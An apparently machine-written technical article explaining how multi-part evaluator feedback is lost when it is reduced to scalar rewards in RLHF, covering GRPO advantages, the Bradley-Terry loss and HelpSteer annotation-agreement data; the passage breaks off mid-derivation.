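# How structured evaluator feedback is kept or lost in reward modelling and policy training

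## From an evaluator's judgement to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's evaluations of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for methods that combine three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to imitate it, and optimising the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers now use a language model as the evaluator, and some leave out the reward model. The evaluation still usually ends in a single number for each answer.

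Evaluators often have more to report than that. A doctor might find a chatbot's reply to a medical question accurate but padded, and notice that it doesn't mention when to go to hospital. *Structured feedback* means a judgement with more than one part, like this one: ratings on several qualities, verdicts on several requirements, or written reasons. These parts can be lost at several points in training, and a fix at one point can't recover what was lost earlier.

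### The pipeline

The model can already write before developers train it on feedback. They have pretrained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers then use feedback because safety, tone and creativity have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

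The usual form of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which an evaluator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning agents, and describes pairwise comparison as a very limited part of that range. Evaluators can also rate every answer in a dataset on fixed *attributes*, such as correctness or verbosity, check an answer against a *rubric*, or write down their reasons. A rubric is a weighted list of *criteria*, each of which is one checkable requirement, usually specific to the prompt.

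Training generates thousands of new answers, most of which no evaluator will read, so developers need a way to produce rewards automatically. They can train a *reward model* on the recorded judgements to predict how evaluators would judge a new answer. Most reward models output a score directly, while a *generative reward model* writes out its reasons before its verdict. Alternatively, developers can use a *judge*, a language model that applies a rubric or compares answers during training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They had a large language model generate questions, each with five to ten weighted criteria, from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A smaller, cheaper model then graded the answers, because grading recurs at every training step while the rubrics are written only once.

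The model in training is the *policy*, and an answer sampled from it during training is a *rollout*. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of rollouts with high rewards and lowers the probability of rollouts with low rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the policy can otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, under the same assumption about how preferences relate to scores.

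### From comparisons to a score

That assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between two scalar scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit the model by adjusting $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Whether those differences match what evaluators value depends on conditions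 that real comparisons can violate.

In a typical reward model, a language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. The list has 4,096 entries in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues. A final layer, the reward head, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products to produce a single score, which is the reward model's only output.

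The labels used to train a reward model contain little information to begin with. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that evaluators may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that evaluators cannot easily detect, as when fluent prose hides a subtle falsehood. Bradley-Terry fitting treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

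### One question, four answers

Suppose that a user asks a medical question, the policy produces four rollouts, and a judge checks each against four yes/no criteria of equal weight. The answer should be correct, state the main recommendation, be concise, and say when to seek urgent care. The full list of verdicts on one answer is its *criterion profile*. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns such a list into one reward, and the usual rule is a weighted average, which *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) gives as

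$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, h_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $h_k(x,y)$ its verdict, 1 for satisfied and 0 for not. (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the plain weighted sum, and the difference is only one of scale.) With four equal weights, the reward is the number of satisfied criteria divided by four.

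The last step is the policy update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ the reward of rollout $i$, and std the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the *advantage*, a signed number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses the rollout. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage.

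| Rollout | Correct | Main recommendation | Concise | Urgent care | Sum | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | +1.41 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.41 |

These advantages use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes it, dividing by the group size. Dividing by the group size minus one would make the nonzero advantages ±1.22 and leave the zeros unchanged.

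A, which is correct but long-winded, has the same sum as B, which is concise but wrong. Both therefore have the same advantage, which is zero, so neither contributes to the reward-driven part of the update. (If all four sums had tied, the whole group would have contributed nothing, a failure known as advantage collapse.) *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies this collision as a general property of adding up points. Feedback on two of the table's criteria is also lost. Every rollout states the main recommendation and none says when to seek urgent care, so both are *inactive criteria*, which shift all four rewards equally and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. The update reinforces C most, even though C omits the urgent-care advice.

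Bhattarai and colleagues observe that suitably different weights avoid collisions. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the order of the table, each of the sixteen possible profiles has a different total. A then scores 12 and B scores 6, and their advantages become +0.73 and −0.73. But these weights make correctness count for more than the other three criteria combined, which the evaluators may never have endorsed.

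### Counting the loss in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the four verdicts are independent and each is as likely to be yes as no, all sixteen profiles are equally likely and a profile carries 4 bits. The sum carries less, because its values cover unequal numbers of profiles: one profile sums to 0, four to 1, six to 2, four to 3 and one to 4. The average information, or entropy, of the sum is

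$$H = -\sum_{s=0}^{4} p_s \log_2 p_s \approx 2.03 \text{ bits}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the sum $s$. Adding up the verdicts therefore discards about 1.97 of the 4 bits. A sum of 2, the score of both A and B, leaves six candidate profiles. One forced comparison between two answers carries at most 1 bit, and that bit has to cover two profiles.

Real verdicts are seldom independent or evenly split, so these figures are a rough guide and do not estimate the loss in any actual dataset. They also describe capacity, which is an upper limit. *STRIDE* (2026) states that a reward cannot provide more guidance than its own entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a pass/fail reward. The guidance can be far less than that limit. Xing shows that a comparison label can be perfectly random, with a full bit of entropy, and carry almost no information about which answer is better, as it would if the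 evaluator flipped a coin.

Under the *data-processing inequality*, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. An advantage computed from the sums, and an update computed from that advantage, therefore cannot restore the profile if the sums are their only information about it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the same inequality further upstream, treating human feedback as two channels in series, one from what people value to what they judge and one from what they judge to what they record. The channel with less capacity limits how much information can pass through both. Cao concludes that, if the capacity is fixed, more labels alone cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. Asking evaluators for more than a choice is one way to change that capacity.

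*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that even a very large reward model does not escape the limit, because a model with a scalar output gives the policy one dimension of feedback whatever its parameter count. The paper is right about dimension, but its stronger claim, that one output carries only a bounded number of bits, needs an extra assumption about how finely the score can vary, since the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 packed a complete profile into one number. However, GRPO has no step that recovers the profile from that number, and treats the total as a measure of overall quality.

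The inequality has two limits. First, it applies only to steps that have no other access to the evidence. The text of each rollout is still available during training, so a second judge could reread answer B and recover its four verdicts, though standard GRPO does not do this. Second, a criterion can still influence training through averages. In the formula of Bhattarai and colleagues, the difference between two rewards is the weighted sum of the differences on each criterion. If verdicts vary independently, correct answers will on average score a quarter of a point higher than incorrect ones. Over many prompts, the policy will therefore shift toward correctness, even though each reward is only a total and does not record which criteria the answer met.

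The supply of information does look small in practice. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning provides a roughly constant number of bits per answer, while supervised training provides more bits for longer answers. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which would supply about 320,000 bits at one bit per sample. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the entire 8-billion-parameter model. That fits the estimate, though an add-on could also succeed for other reasons.

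### Losses that do no harm

Some of what aggregation discards is random error in the judge's scores, which is worth discarding. Bhattarai and colleagues show that averaging four equally weighted criteria cuts the variance of the error to a quarter of that for a single criterion, if the errors are independent and equal in size. Averaging does not remove errors that the criteria share, such as those of a judge that is too lenient toward confident prose on all four.

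Ratings can also duplicate each other. If "correct" and "contains no factual errors" always receive the same verdict, the second adds no information, so an evaluator can drop it. Keeping it would count correctness twice in the sum. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* describes real rubric criteria as numerous and fragmented, and groups related ones into broader dimensions before analysing them.

A single score can even be sufficient. Yazdani and colleagues consider rubrics whose criteria all reflect one underlying quality, as the questions in a school test reflect one ability. Under the simplest statistical model of such a test, in which questions differ in difficulty but discriminate equally well, the number of correct answers determines the ranking, regardless of which questions were answered correctly. It is doubtful that the medical rubric resembles such a test, because a response can score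 well on concision and poorly on accuracy, or the reverse, as A and B do.

### Present, rewarded, learned

A claim that training "kept" part of the feedback can mean that a model's internal representation contains the information, that the reward score depends on it, or that the policy's behaviour reflects it. A reward model could encode that answer B is wrong and still give B the same score as A, and a policy could train on a reward that penalises errors without becoming more accurate.

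Researchers usually test whether information is present with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later computation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from a language model's representation and checked whether the model's predictions changed. The predictions did not necessarily rely on the properties that probes could easily detect.

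Reward models seem to hold distinctions that their scores lose. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) found answers with nearly identical scores but clearly separate hidden states. Its method links rollouts with similar hidden states and smooths the rewards along those links before computing advantages. This improved on plain GRPO by up to 6.3 points on Arena-Hard and 8.27 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of open-ended answers. The controls make the result more persuasive, because links built from the scores alone gave little or no gain, and assigning the hidden states to the wrong rollouts made training worse than plain GRPO. The method takes its information from before the reward head, so the gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The results do not identify which qualities the scores had lost.

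*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides the avoidable error of a fitted reward into two parts. One comes from distinctions that the representation discards, and the other from preferences that no single score could reproduce. A richer representation reduces the first but can increase the second, because it exposes more disagreements that have to be reconciled in a single score.

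The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so one can calculate how much each component of the network adds to it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these calculated contributions with the effect of swapping a component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. Across about 695 answer pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. The calculated contributions did not show what the score depended on, and finding that out required an intervention.

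The trained policy's behaviour needs its own test. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training language models to generate models of business processes, with rewards that combined several kinds of quality. Compared with the reward without extra weight on semantic quality, the reward with it raised pragmatic quality by 0.038 but lowered semantic quality itself by 0.019, a small but statistically significant drop.

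## Deciding what evaluators should record

Before training starts, developers decide what evaluators will record. If an evaluator records only which of two answers they prefer, the label doesn't show whether that answer was more accurate or just shorter. Richer formats keep more of the evaluator's judgement but take more time, and some of what they add is repetition or noise. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a useful example because the company changed the format between releases and published how closely its annotators agreed.

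### One choice, and how strong it is

Evaluators can choose the better of two answers overall without a definition of quality. But the work grows quickly with the number of answers, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *HELPSTEER*. Four answers require six comparisons to cover every pair, but only four ratings if each is rated separately. Ten answers require 45 comparisons or ten ratings. Overall judgements aren't especially reliable either. When the same researchers asked volunteers to rank three models' answers by helpfulness, agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

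Recording how strongly an evaluator prefers one answer requires almost no extra reading. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They offered no option for a tie, to discourage noncommittal responses, although annotators could reject both answers as invalid. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, so the comparisons picked up differences that the ratings had missed.

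Agreement on strength needs a measure that penalises a flat contradiction more than a near miss. The HelpSteer papers use Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that one annotator scored $i$ and another scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

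Kappa was 0.489 on the raw preferences. The researchers kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs where those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero, about 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. Much of the final agreement therefore comes from selecting which annotations and pairs to keep, and agreement between two new annotators on new pairs would probably be closer to the raw figure.

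Forcing a choice can also hide ties. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tell annotators who consider two answers tied to prefer the shorter one slightly. Some "slightly better" labels therefore reflect only the difference in length, which matters if developers train a reward model on preference strength.

### Ratings on fixed attributes

The original HelpSteer asked annotators to rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

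- *Helpfulness* is how useful the answer is overall.
- *Correctness* means that the answer contains no mistakes and covers everything the instruction requires.
- *Coherence* means that it is clear, consistent with itself and free of repetition.
- *Complexity* runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
- *Verbosity* runs from terse to long-winded.

On the last two scales, neither end is better in itself. The definition of correctness covers both accuracy and completeness, so an answer to a medical question that gives the wrong dose could lose the same two points as one that omits the urgent-care advice. The HelpSteer3 guidelines partly separate these cases by adding tick boxes under the correctness rating, including one for incorrect information and another for missing key information.

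Only one annotator rated each of HelpSteer's 37,120 answers, so nobody could measure agreement between annotators. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators instead of 200 and had at least three rate each answer. They added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 annotators per answer. They discarded about half of all annotations and kept 21,362 rated answers.

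| Attribute | Agreement at first | After improvements | After final filter | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
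| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on edge cases, such as whether to consider earlier turns when rating coherence. The team also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and kept only the three ratings closest to each other. The final filter dropped about 10% of samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed too much. It raised agreement on helpfulness and correctness by about 0.08, but on complexity and verbosity by only 0.01, so filtering a dataset on one attribute doesn't necessarily make its other ratings reliable.

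Agreement on coherence is low partly because most answers scored high, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly all answers score high, annotators often match by chance, so even a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. A low kappa can mean careless annotators or an attribute that hardly varies, and the spread of the scores helps to tell which.

Discarding so many ratings is expensive, but it seemed to improve the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, fell from 93.7% to 92.3% when they trained on all the annotations instead of the three most similar. However, the filter removes sincere differences in taste along with careless ratings because it can't distinguish between them.

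### How many dimensions the ratings contain

A dataset with five ratings per answer may measure fewer than five separate dimensions of judgement. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943, so for most purposes they are one dimension. A straight-line prediction of either rating from the other accounts for about 89% of the variance, and predicting helpfulness from correctness gives a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. When both ratings are put on the same scale, a single combination of them captures 97% of their joint variation.

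Using the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted helpfulness from correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone would explain 72.7%, since its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, so the other three attributes together add about 0.3 percentage points.

Verbosity, by contrast, has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance. Because helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, the correlation between verbosity and correctness must lie between −0.28 and 0.39. The ratings therefore contain at least two dimensions, roughly quality and length. Correlations with helpfulness are not enough to determine whether complexity is a third, because complexity and verbosity could be almost identical or almost unrelated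 and still fit the published numbers.

Correctness and helpfulness overlap heavily, and part of this must be real dependence, since a wrong answer is seldom useful. The definitions add to the overlap. HelpSteer's correctness includes completeness, which is a large part of what makes an answer useful. The HelpSteer3 guidelines define helpfulness as an overall rating that accounts for all the other attributes.

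A *halo effect* could also contribute. This is the tendency to let an overall impression colour ratings of separate qualities, as when an annotator likes a fluent answer and marks it as correct without checking the facts. The agreement figures allow a rough test. Suppose that annotators' errors on the two attributes were independent. Random error would then put a ceiling on the correlation, even if the attributes were truly identical. If we treat kappa as a measure of reliability, the average of three ratings with an agreement of 0.79 has a reliability of

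$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

and the ceiling is about 0.92 as well. The observed 0.943 is above it. The margin is small and the calculation is approximate, but it suggests that annotators who overrate an answer's correctness tend to overrate its helpfulness too. A halo effect would produce that pattern. Unfortunately, so would a conscientious annotator who missed a factual error, because an answer that looks right also looks useful.

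A developer can test for a halo effect by rewriting some answers to be more polished without changing any facts, then having new annotators rate both versions. If the polished versions get higher correctness ratings, there is a halo. The correctness column then partly repeats the annotators' overall impression, and having separate people check only the facts could recover real information. If the overlap instead reflects a genuine dependence between the ratings, a second column mostly helps with exceptions, such as an answer that is accurate but useless to the person who asked.

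The overlap also depends on which answers people are rating. Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.635 to 0.498. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models, whose answers were nearly all coherent, so factual accuracy determined how helpful an answer was. Correctness scores also became more spread out, which alone tends to raise their correlation with helpfulness.

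### Criteria, marked passages and written reasons

Prompt-specific criteria can capture requirements that fixed lists of attributes leave out, such as "says when to seek urgent care", and each criterion gets its own verdict. This shifts work from judging to writing, because every prompt needs a new list, although a language model can draft the lists, as one did for Bhattarai and colleagues. Narrow yes/no questions should leave less room for interpretation than a five-point scale. But agreement between evaluators is harder to measure, since each criterion applies to one prompt and receives only a handful of verdicts. Developers have to pool many criteria to get a stable agreement figure, and a high pooled figure can hide some badly worded criteria.

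Marked passages record where a problem is. Their number and length vary a lot by task. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of research proposals with an average of 16 comments each, attached to passages of about 115 characters, and a set of student essays with about one comment each, attached to about six characters. Reviewers have to read closely to mark passages. Two reviewers can object to the same fault but mark different sentences, so a measure of agreement has to consider overlap in location as well as in content. The proposal comments all came from one reviewer, so there is no way to distinguish that reviewer's habits from a shared standard.

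Written reasons are the most open format, and the only one in which evaluators can raise a consideration the developers hadn't thought of. Both HelpSteer preference datasets include them. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had few constraints and wrote 483 characters on average. Annotators for HelpSteer3 were asked for one or two sentences, which reduced the average to 215. Length doesn't guarantee an explanation, since only about half of the opening or closing statements of preference in the earlier dataset contained the word "because", and most of the rest gave no reason in that sentence.

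For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords associated with each attribute. Coherence came up in 49.5% of them, correctness in 49.4%, verbosity in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. Correctness came up more often for science and engineering questions (62.4%) and coding (55.1%) than for multilingual conversations (41.9%), where the justifications were also much shorter.

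These rates depend heavily on the counting method. For the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the original keyword count found correctness in 12.9% and verbosity in 4.0%. A language model that answered yes or no for each justification found them in 61.4% and 23.6%. The HelpSteer3 paper recounted the same dataset with the same keywords and got 67.7% and 46.5%. The original count used one justification per pair and the recount seems to have used all of them, but the two sets have almost the same average length, so that can't explain the fivefold gap in correctness. The low figures look unreliable. The plausible figures also differ in how they rank the attributes. Coherence is nearly level with correctness in the recount, but is mentioned half as often as correctness according to the language model.

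The written justifications help explain why verbosity ratings correlate with helpfulness at only 0.06. By the recount, nearly half the justifications for the same answers mention length or detail, and the keyword list contains both "concise" and "comprehensive". If some annotators praise brevity and others praise thoroughness, depending on the question, the effects cancel out in the correlation even if length matters a great deal to evaluators. A written reason would keep the direction of the preference in each case, provided that later training uses the text.

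### Turning comments into criteria

Many organisations already have written feedback as comments in the margins of drafts. Yoshida and colleagues at Sakana AI tried to turn such comments into a rubric that a model can apply to new documents. A language model reads the comments and proposes criteria. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes a few example passages with their comments. The model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer said about each marked passage. A judge scores how well each prediction matches the real comment, from 0 to 10. In the next round, the model revises the rubric with access to the criteria it used for each comment and how well the prediction did. After ten rounds, the researchers choose the version that does best on a separate set of documents.

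The 118 comments on seven research proposals yielded five criteria at first and nine after revision. The first five covered missing citations, unscientific tone, overly broad research questions, unexplained theories and vague methods. Revision added criteria for misplaced content, unclear wording and literature reviews that merely list papers, plus one for praise. The other eight all penalise faults, and this imbalance can affect what a policy learns.

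Several things disappear on the way:

- **The substance of an objection.** One proposal listed heavy computing needs as a drawback. The reviewer replied that training needs those resources but deployment doesn't, which might make it an advantage. The predicted comment only discussed computing resources in general, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10.
- **The reviewer's practical knowledge.** A student planned to recruit 50 healthcare workers and 50 teachers, and the reviewer thought this unrealistic for a bachelor's thesis. That became a criterion about vague methods. The judgement about what a student can manage survives only in an attached example.
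- **Severity.** Each of the five initial criteria carries the same weight of minus one point, whether the fault is a colloquial phrase or a research question that is far too broad.
- **Location.** The method receives the marked passages as input, so the rubric contains no tested ability to find the places that need a comment.

The revised rubric improved predictions of the comments, but by less on real comments than the overall average suggests. Across nine tasks, the average prediction score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the revised one. Seven of those tasks used synthetic comments that a language model had written from an existing rubric, so there was a clear set of criteria to recover. The gain averaged about 2.4 points on these tasks, compared with 0.7 on real comments about essays and 0.4 on real comments about proposals, where the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42. The proposal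 gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In the main experiments, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and judged the matches. For a developer with many old comments, this looks like a good way to draft criteria for an expert to correct, but not a replacement for the comments themselves.

### When finer feedback did not help

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that, for text-to-image models, whether a model learns more from twelve ratings than from one depends on which attributes are rated.

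The experiment started with about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people according to how well it satisfied them. One reward model learned to predict the average human rating directly from the image and its prompt. The fine-grained model first predicted up to twelve attributes, then combined those predictions linearly into an overall score. Eight attributes concerned image quality, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny, and four concerned whether it matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt. AI models supplied the attribute labels because collecting them from people would have cost too much.

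The model with only the coarse ratings predicted held-out human ratings better, using fewer labels. The researchers then generated new images and picked 194 pairs on which the two reward models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair, preferring the coarse model's choice in 25.6% of judgements and the fine-grained model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%. So neither kind of feedback had an advantage on the new images.

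In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that depended on exactly three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time the fine-grained model did better than the coarse one, as long as it had those three attributes. Adding the other image-quality attributes made little difference, and the model's performance dropped sharply when it had only those others.

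The two-stage design explains much of this. The fine-grained model scored each image only from its list of attributes, so the score could not reflect anything people cared about that wasn't on the list. The coarse model had no such restriction. The result is therefore good evidence against computing a reward only from a list of guessed attributes. It is weaker evidence against asking people for more detail, since no human provided the detailed training labels and a developer could use the attributes alongside the overall rating.

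In the human comparisons, an overall choice between two images took 52.7 seconds on average. Choosing the more distorted image took 56.1 seconds, and choosing the funnier one took 12.8. All eight quality attributes together took about 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall choice, although people who answered all the questions in one sitting might be quicker. Some questions yielded very little information, because people were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6% of judgements and which was more disturbing in 83.2%.

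### Checks to run before training

A pilot with a few hundred answers and at least three annotators per answer is enough to catch most of these problems before developers pay for a full dataset. The annotators should include people who will work on the real task. The answers should come from the model the developers intend to train, because stronger models changed the correlations in HelpSteer2.

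A good first step is a correlation matrix of all the attributes, not just each one's correlation with the overall rating. If two attributes correlate nearly as strongly as their reliability allows, treating them as one until an experiment shows otherwise avoids double counting. Pairs with low correlations are worth plotting too, because an attribute like verbosity may have its best value in the middle, or a best value that depends on the prompt, and a correlation will miss both.

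It helps to compute agreement for each attribute both before and after removing outliers, and to report both figures with the spread of the scores. If agreement is low and the spread is wide, the guidelines probably need work, as HelpSteer2's did at first. If nearly every answer gets the same score, a reward model can learn little from the attribute, however carefully people apply it.

Finally, measure how much each attribute adds to a prediction of the overall judgement. Fit a regression with all the attributes, then refit it without attribute $k$ and take the difference in the share of variance explained:

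$$\Delta R^2_k = R^2_{\text{all}} - R^2_{\text{all except } k}$$

This comparison should use answers that the regression has not seen, since extra attributes always appear to help on the data used for fitting. When two attributes overlap, each can show a small difference because the other carries much of the same information, so they should be removed one at a time, with the regression refitted after each removal.

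An attribute can be worth collecting even if it barely improves the prediction of helpfulness. In the original HelpSteer, verbosity added almost nothing to that prediction. Yet when Wang and colleagues left it out while training a model to write answers with specified attribute scores, the model's score on MT Bench, a test with 80 two-part questions, fell from 7.54 to 7.07 out of 10. Developers can find such attributes by also predicting each attribute from all the others. If much of an attribute's variation remains unexplained and evaluators agree well on its scores, it measures something the others do not, and developers may want to control it even if it doesn't make answers better on average.

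## Fitting one score to pairwise choices, and checking what it kept

Developers convert each record of an evaluator's judgements into a training label. For an ordinary reward model, the label is just a pair of answers and which one the evaluator preferred. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe in unusual detail how much they left out at this step. Their OpenAI project trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found.

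Each comparison took a contractor about ten minutes. In the full procedure, contractors rated how trustworthy the references were and marked every claim in both answers for support and relevance. They then compared the answers on several points, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training used only the sign of the overall verdict, so "better" and "much better" became the same label.

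The researchers also trained the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this didn't make it significantly better at predicting the verdict. This is weak evidence against the annotations, because contractors had to fill them in on only 10% of tasks for most of the project. The test also measured only verdict prediction, so it would miss any improvement in spotting unsupported claims that didn't also improve the model's verdicts.

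### What a label does to the scores

Bradley-Terry training minimises this loss on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap $\Delta$ between the winner's score and the loser's. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is the probability the model gives to the loser being preferred. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the gap grows.

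Suppose answer A to the medical question is correct but long-winded, answer B is concise but wrong, and an evaluator prefers A because of B's error. The reward model gets the same training signal as if the evaluator had liked A for its length, and it can lower its loss by rewarding length. Only pairs in which the longer answer loses can correct this. Developers who drop the evaluators' reasons therefore need more varied pairs to compensate.

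The push is also the same for a slight preference and a strong one. Collecting many judgements of the same pair recovers some information about strength. If 95% of evaluators prefer one answer to another, the fitted gap settles near 2.94, and if 75% do, near 1.10. But the gap measures how consistently evaluators agree rather than how much they care, so a trivial improvement that everyone notices gets a larger gap than a major one that a quarter of evaluators miss.

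Developers handle ties differently. Nakano and colleagues kept them, using labels that give each answer a 50% chance of winning, which pulls the two scores together. *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, as when two annotators slightly prefer one answer and a third slightly prefers the other. Such pairs are noisy, but they are the most direct evidence that a difference, say in formatting, doesn't matter much. Without them, the reward model can learn this only from pairs where the better-formatted answer wins about half the time.

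Comparison labels don't record absolute quality either. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones can get the same label. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could say that neither answer was valid, but the researchers excluded those judgements before training.

Finally, the fit averages over people who want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal what kinds of evaluators made them. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them 2, 1, 3 and half 3, 1, 2. Everyone's second choice is answer 2 in the first population and answer 1 in the second, but the pairwise data are identical, and a reward model gives all three answers the same score. Asking each person to rank all three would distinguish the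 two populations.

### The closest fit that one score allows

Even unlimited comparisons can contain preferences that no set of scores reproduces. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training does in that case. Suppose that evaluators prefer one answer to another in a share $\omega$ of comparisons, and the reward model predicts a share $q$. The average loss on that pair splits into two parts:

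$$-\omega \log q - (1-\omega)\log(1-q) = H(\omega) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, q)$$

$H(\omega)$ is the unpredictability of the evaluators' own choices, which no reward model can change. The other term is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, q) = \omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}$$

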